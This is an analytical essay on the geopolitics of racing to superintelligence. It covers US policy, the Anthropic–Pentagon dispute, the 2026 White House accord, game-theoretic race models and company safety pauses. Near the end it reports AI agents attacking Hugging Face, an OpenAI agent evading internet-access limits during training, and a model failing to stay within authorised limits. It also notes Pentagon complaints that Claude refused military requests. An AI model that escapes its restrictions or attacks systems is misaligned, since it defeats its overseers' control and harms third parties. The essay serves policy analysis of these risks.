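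People who call AI a threat to survival disagree about whose survival is at stake. Yudkowsky means humanity's, which would justify stopping everyone, including the United States. American officials more often mean that the country could lose its leading position, and that would justify going faster. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as calling the risk of not being first "high".

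Securitisation has taken an unusual form in Washington. Officials describe a contest that the country must win, but they have used this mainly to argue against binding rules on AI companies. Exceptional measures could still come later. The executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in official language also gave the government 60 days to propose a federal definition, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If the definition covers ordinary AI, a future emergency law about superintelligence could apply to almost any modern software.

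### The case for putting government in charge

Leaving AI with private companies concentrates power too. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service for a naval attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea. Whether or not he was right, nobody had elected him to make decisions about the war. Corporate boards may be a weak check on company leaders. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

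If superintelligence could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, an elected government seems a more legitimate owner than a chief executive, because voters can remove a government, legislatures can cut its budget, and courts can overrule it. Most people would be alarmed if a company owned nuclear weapons, even if its managers were sensible.

The checks on an elected government depend on people knowing what it is doing, so a secret AI project would weaken them. A government also already has an army and a police force. A company that built superintelligence would have to acquire its own forces or persuade the state to cooperate, which would give others a chance to resist. An elected government starts out more accountable than a company, but could do more harm if its leader wanted to stay in power.

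Who owns the AI may matter less than how many independent people must agree before anyone can use it against the public. Several companies competing under public laws, with auditors and courts able to inspect their models, would probably be safer than a single company or a single secret agency. However, the best argument for a government project is that it could pool the country's lead over other countries and use it for safety work, which would be harder with several competing companies.

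### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fought over who should set the limits on military AI. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the department but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses".

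The Pentagon could keep its promise to act lawfully and still do much of what Anthropic feared. Its own directive restricts autonomous weapons but does not ban them. American agencies have bought location data and other personal information from commercial brokers without a warrant. AI could quickly combine such data into a record of millions of people's lives, which would take a person years.

In February, Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and declared it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could expose the government to sabotage or disruption. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and told contractors not to use it in their defence work.

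The Pentagon's case was mainly about reliability. According to court records, Claude refused some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work, but kept its two restrictions. A later disagreement over a sensitive military operation abroad made officials more afraid that the model would fail when they needed it. Commanders can plan around a weapon's known limits more easily than around software that may refuse an order in the middle of an operation.

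Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, under two different laws, and the results conflict.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| What the law covers | Mainly adversaries who might sabotage government systems | Anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
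| Was it punishment for Anthropic's views? | Yes | No, it followed from the company's refusal of contract terms |

The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their reasoning that the matter depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had read the word "manipulate" more broadly than Congress intended.

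Both decisions still stood after the September ruling. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the Washington ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it. Anthropic said it might seek further review.

The Pentagon can fairly argue that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. But it could have ended the contract and bought another model. The supply-chain label also affected what other companies could use. If using the label this way becomes normal, developers will have a strong financial reason to drop their own restrictions, including the rules against coups that Davidson and his co-authors recommend. Company restrictions are a fragile safeguard anyway, since the Pentagon needs only one capable supplier willing to work without them. Limits on domestic surveillance would last longer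 if Congress made them law.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Four days after losing in Washington, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed an accord with Trump at the White House. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and OpenAI's president also signed. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, an Associated Press report carried by WSVN, describes the accord as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

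The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will also check it, and a committee of independent directors will receive the results. The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a common test, and according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*, it gained no power to fine a company or block a model. The signatories left open the possibility of making the promises law later.

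Some companies were already doing much of this, but the accord is a change of direction for the administration, according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026). Trump had dismissed fears of AI catastrophe as a hoax, and his officials had distrusted outside evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down.

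On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee of officials. Jay Clayton chairs it while remaining director of national intelligence. His deputies are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President Vance and Hegseth among the members, and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

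The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which gave it until mid-February 2027 to finish its work. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological dangers, and the control of models. The Force must also report on threats to civil liberties and the risks of excessive regulation, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, which draws on a copy of the charter obtained by POLITICO. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles can extend the Force's term or transfer its work to another agency.

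*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force has told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But one of the Force's tasks is to consider whether the law should require such reports, so the warning has little legal weight of its own. Any penalty would have to come from an agency with existing powers. One candidate is the Justice Department, which announced its own task force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the department's task force will coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI and act as the department's main link to the Force.

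| Measure | What it does | Legal force | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Companies promise internal controls and outside audits | None | Company boards; Trump also promised a committee of about ten people |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates agencies and recommends policy | Agencies act under their existing powers | The president and his chief of staff |
| Justice Department task force | Coordinates investigations and lawsuits | Existing criminal and civil law | The attorney general, with courts deciding each case |

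None of this amounts to a government takeover of AI, and the Force could end up recommending clear public rules. Its weakness is its oversight. The official responsible for a report on threats to civil liberties also leads the intelligence agencies, and Hegseth is a member of the Force while his department is in a dispute with one of the companies the Force will advise on. Both answer to the president. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacked authorisation from Congress. A law could give the Force firmer powers and require it to publish its findings and let an independent inspector examine its work.

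### Allies and countries without frontier AI

Trump's view that there will be a winner and no second place is bad for Britain, Japan and Germany as well as China. If the United States alone had superintelligence, its allies would depend on it for their security, much of their economic growth and perhaps the safety of the technology. They would also have less to offer in return, because the United States values its allies partly for their bases, troops, intelligence and markets, and a country with a decisive strategic advantage might need few of these.

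An ally can quickly cut off access to a shared technology, as the United States did to Britain in the 1940s. British scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs, and the two governments had agreed to cooperate, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of this cooperation. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and full cooperation resumed in 1958, by which time Britain also had a hydrogen bomb. France, which doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend Europe, tested a bomb in 1960. Allies shut out of American superintelligence might also start their own projects, adding competitors to the race. If progress were fast, however, they would have less time to catch up than Britain and France had.

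In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 allies and partners buy advanced AI chips with few limits but capped sales to most other countries, including NATO members Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. A later president could bring back something similar, so a country whose hospitals, banks and army depend on American AI takes a political risk.

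Allies have leverage for now. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and Japan supplies essential chemicals and equipment. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, an American-led agreement on supply chains, anticipates growth at every level of the AI industry. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's foreign ministry published, calls for trusted collaboration on minerals, energy and chips. Such agreements may make allies richer, but supplying parts for a data centre does not give a country a say in what the data centre's owner does with superintelligence.

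Allies' leverage may also be short-lived. The United States already has enormous numbers of chips, which would keep working if ASML stopped delivering its machines. If AI could later design a substitute for those machines, the Netherlands would lose its bargaining power. Allies would do better to ask for something lasting while the United States still needs them, such as seats on a project's oversight board, guaranteed access to models, or physical custody of some of its chips. Custody could also help reassure China, as Patell and Guest suggest.

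Countries that supply nothing essential have less to bargain with. They can play the United States and China off against each other as long as both offer good models, but a monopoly would end that. They can also use open-weight models, which no foreign government can switch off, but security rules against publishing dangerous models could stop the release of new ones. If the United States shared the benefits, as Aschenbrenner promises, these countries might become much richer than they are today, but they could not enforce the promise. They would also be in danger if the project lost control of its AI, and they would have no say in how much risk it took.

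## Whether security competition creates the danger it is meant to stop

A government that expects its rival to rush AI development has a reason to rush too, so even the leading powers may have less choice than they seem to about how much risk to take. Critics of racing conclude that security competition makes unsafe AI more likely, even if every government would prefer to be careful.

### When rushing pays

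In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. In the first game, each country decides once whether to cooperate or to sabotage the other. Both economies grow faster if both countries cooperate than if both sabotage, but each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. To take invented figures, both might grow by 4 per cent a year if they cooperated and by 2 per cent if both sabotaged, while a lone saboteur would grow by 5 per cent and its victim by 1 per cent. Each would then sabotage the other, and both would grow by 2 per cent instead of 4.

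Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might yield. Each makes the competition fiercer, which is surprising for repeated play because rivals who expect to meet again can often keep the peace by threatening to retaliate. With the invented figures, a threat of permanent retaliation would prevent sabotage if each round had at least a one in three chance of being followed by another. But if a wonder weapon raised the lone saboteur's payoff from 5 to 10, that chance would have to be at least three in four, and the weapon might itself end the contest.

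In the last version, both countries also face dangers that build up over time, including misuse of AI, loss of control and the spread of the technology. Root finds that these dangers could make cooperation worthwhile. If each year of unrestrained competition carried a 3 per cent risk of catastrophe, the risk over ten years would be about 26 per cent. A government that planned ten years ahead would have much more reason to cooperate than one that considered only the coming year.

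Countries can also compete by neglecting safety. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One country builds AGI first, but the other also benefits as the technology spreads. They conclude that countries are likely to accelerate if the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk. If the risk is greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

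An invented example shows both cases. Two countries are racing to build AGI, and each can accelerate or be careful. Being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 40. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to be first, but a country that accelerates alone comes first 80 per cent of the time. Only an AGI from an accelerated project can cause a disaster, which would be worth −300 to each country.

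| | If the risk of disaster is 5 per cent | If the risk of disaster is 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates | 76 for that country, 40 for the other | 64 for that country, 28 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 55 each | 40 each |

When the risk is 5 per cent, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 55 instead of the 70 they would get if both were careful. At 10 per cent, a country does better by being careful if its rival is careful. If its rival accelerates, it should accelerate too, because most of the danger would come from the rival anyway. A country's only reason to accelerate is then the fear that the other will. With these figures, being careful becomes the better response to a careful rival once the risk passes 7.5 per cent, and above 30 per cent a country should be careful even if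 its rival is not.

A country without a rival would have no reason to accelerate, since it would be first at either pace. Competition therefore creates all the danger in this example, but only because we assume in it that careful work is safe. If AGI were equally dangerous at either pace, ending the race would only delay the disaster. Acceleration would also be less harmful than it looks here if Sarah Kreps is right that a faster race could be more stable, as she argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

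Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks. If the governments disagree, the less worried one can determine what both do. In the example, an American government that put the risk at 5 per cent would accelerate regardless of what China did. A Chinese government that put it at 15 per cent would prefer mutual restraint, but it would accelerate too if it expected the Americans to. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar problem called the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

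### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of the research organisation Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They take two assumptions from supporters of racing such as Aschenbrenner. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

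If both assumptions are true, the leading country must avoid three dangers to win. Its rival would see the project as a threat to its own survival and might attack. If the country avoided a war, it could lose control of an AI able to defeat any army, including its own. Katzke and Futerman think only very rapid progress would bring a decisive advantage, because rivals could match slower progress or interfere with it. Such rapid progress would also leave the least time to work out how to control the AI. Finally, if the country kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their own legislature and courts as over foreign armies.

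Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war, and find none convincing. The rival might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it wouldn't be racing. The leader might hide its project, but the project would probably be too big to hide. Or the rival might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Chinese spying creates another dilemma, because it would erase the American lead if it succeeded and leave China with more reason to attack if it failed.

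They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same, so even weak verification could be enough. The earlier example with a 10 per cent risk of disaster is also a trust dilemma, but there the likelihood would have to exceed 67 per cent. The quality of verification needed therefore depends on how much worse leaders think a race would be than mutual restraint. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also suggest that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

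Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows why a rational government might race anyway. In this example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers that just as bad. It therefore builds superintelligence, despite the risk to humanity. An agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent to change this decision.

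Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who fully accept both assumptions, but a country can have other reasons to race. It might expect its rival to recognise the importance of superintelligence later, and want to finish before then. They dismiss this case too quickly, although a large American project could alert China sooner. A country might also accept both assumptions but trust its nuclear weapons to deter an attack until the project is finished. This is more plausible than they suggest, given the evidence that an open attack is unlikely.

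Other governments may only want a strong technology industry. Katzke and Futerman describe a general technological lead over China as the dominant aim in American politics, and they distinguish it from a race to superintelligence. Someone who supports only this aim avoids the trap but loses much of the argument for drastic measures. If superintelligence would not give one country decisive power, the United States could tolerate coming second and would have much less reason to start a secret state project or sabotage China's.

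### Protective measures that can backfire

Katzke and Futerman think countries could verify a ban on superintelligence because very large data centres are visible in satellite images. But inspectors would probably need to see more than that, and what they learned could help an attacker. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms-control agreements are rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but not so much that they make it less secure. Threats of sabotage worsen this trade-off, since a government that fears an attack would be reluctant to show foreigners its data centres' power and cooling systems.

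Spreading chips across many sites protects them from attack but can make a ban harder to verify. When MIRI researchers drafted a treaty against superintelligence, they thought intelligence agencies would have trouble finding sites with fewer than 100 advanced chips. A country that spread 10,000 chips evenly across 200 buildings would have only 50 in each. Training a leading model across so many small sites would be difficult with current methods, but Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this could change. A government could reduce the problem by telling inspectors where all its sites are, but this would give up some of the protection.

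Secrecy also keeps out people who might notice that an AI is unsafe. Two outside organisations, Transluce and METR, helped uncover or explain the AI intrusions of 2026. Neither could have examined a classified project without security clearances. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety and for the public to debate the risks.

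Some secrecy is still useful, because thieves could run a stolen model without its safeguards. A government could give security clearances to a few outside evaluators, but a small group chosen by the government might miss problems that many independent researchers would find.

Fear of losing a race can also weaken safety rules. Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, after supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The moratorium did not become law.

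Abiri argues that giving up safety rules makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, if the rules slow companies down, and if moving faster makes the country safer overall. He doubts all three. As evidence that leads are short, he says the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. But such percentages can understate the American lead. Epoch AI estimates it at seven months, which suggests it is short but real. Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. A long safety test before each release would still take time, even though clear rules may well help companies plan.

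### Whether China is racing to AGI

Talk of a race could also push China into one. In 1960 many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 American intelligence had found that the Soviets had very few, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built a larger force. The American missiles made it harder for Soviet leaders to accept a small arsenal, though there were other reasons for the Soviet build-up.

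In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) testified to a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, including in factories, hospitals and government services, rather than pursue AGI. They see robots as a particular priority. Chinese companies also spend far less on AI than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

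Other evidence is less reassuring. Chan says DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve AGI, and Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report headed "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". Chan also attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital. A country that lacks the resources to race may behave much like one that does not want to, so China's current behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with ten times as many chips.

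China had planned since 2014 to become a leader in semiconductors, but Chan says American export controls in the first Trump administration and under Biden turned this into an all-out effort, which he compares to the Manhattan Project. Chinese chips made up nearly 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90 per cent before 2023. Chan still supports selective controls, which he thinks have slowed Chinese AI for now but may speed up Chinese chip-making in the longer run. If he is right, the United States will have less leverage in future negotiations, because China will have less to fear from losing access to foreign chips.

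This shows that Beijing can respond to American pressure with a national programme, though it does not prove that China has joined a race to superintelligence. Beijing might respond the same way if Washington announced a Manhattan Project for AGI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues more broadly that the American approach risks conflict with China and could undo progress towards a global framework for AI safety.

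Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying that invokes a supposed race comes from technology companies, some of which may be exaggerating the threat. The companies' interest in lighter regulation is a reason to check their claims about China carefully, but those claims could still be true.

### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise in its risk-management policy that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This supports the claim that racing weakens caution, because whether Anthropic pauses now depends partly on its competitive position. But its closest competitors include other American companies, so it might have made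 the same change even if China had no AI industry.

Events later in the year count against the strongest version of the claim. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

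In September, one of OpenAI's agents got round limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

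OpenAI stopped without waiting for its competitors to agree to do the same, so a company can stop despite competition. But it was responding to failures it had already seen, and by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. It also had commercial reasons to act, since few customers would want an agent that might hack strangers and expose its users to lawsuits. A company willing to pause for a few weeks after an accident might not be willing to pause for a year over a danger that is still hypothetical.

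Dario Amodei called for a more lasting slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's position, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

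Altman's promise shows how one company's commitment can encourage another's, as Katzke and Futerman hope will happen between states. The calls for a joint slowdown are weaker evidence that companies face a trust dilemma, because companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to slow down. Stronger evidence would be companies keeping their promises when they could gain by breaking them. A leading company may also favor a slowdown because it would preserve its lead. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was trying to catch up, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

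The US government was less willing to slow down than several of the AI companies. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, 2026) reports President Trump's response to their appeals, and Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan from the same month, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Competition with China may have made him less cautious, but he had also dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a hoax. A president who thinks the danger is small has little reason to slow down even without a foreign rival, so his response does not show how much of the problem comes from security competition.

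A government project would face different pressures from a company. It would have no customers to lose, it could more easily keep an accident secret, and its leaders might fear a foreign enemy more than a company fears a competitor. But governments, unlike companies, can sign treaties, admit foreign inspectors and require every domestic developer to slow down. No government has publicly had to decide whether to halt its own frontier AI project after an accident, so the company pauses of 2026 are only weak evidence of what a state would do.
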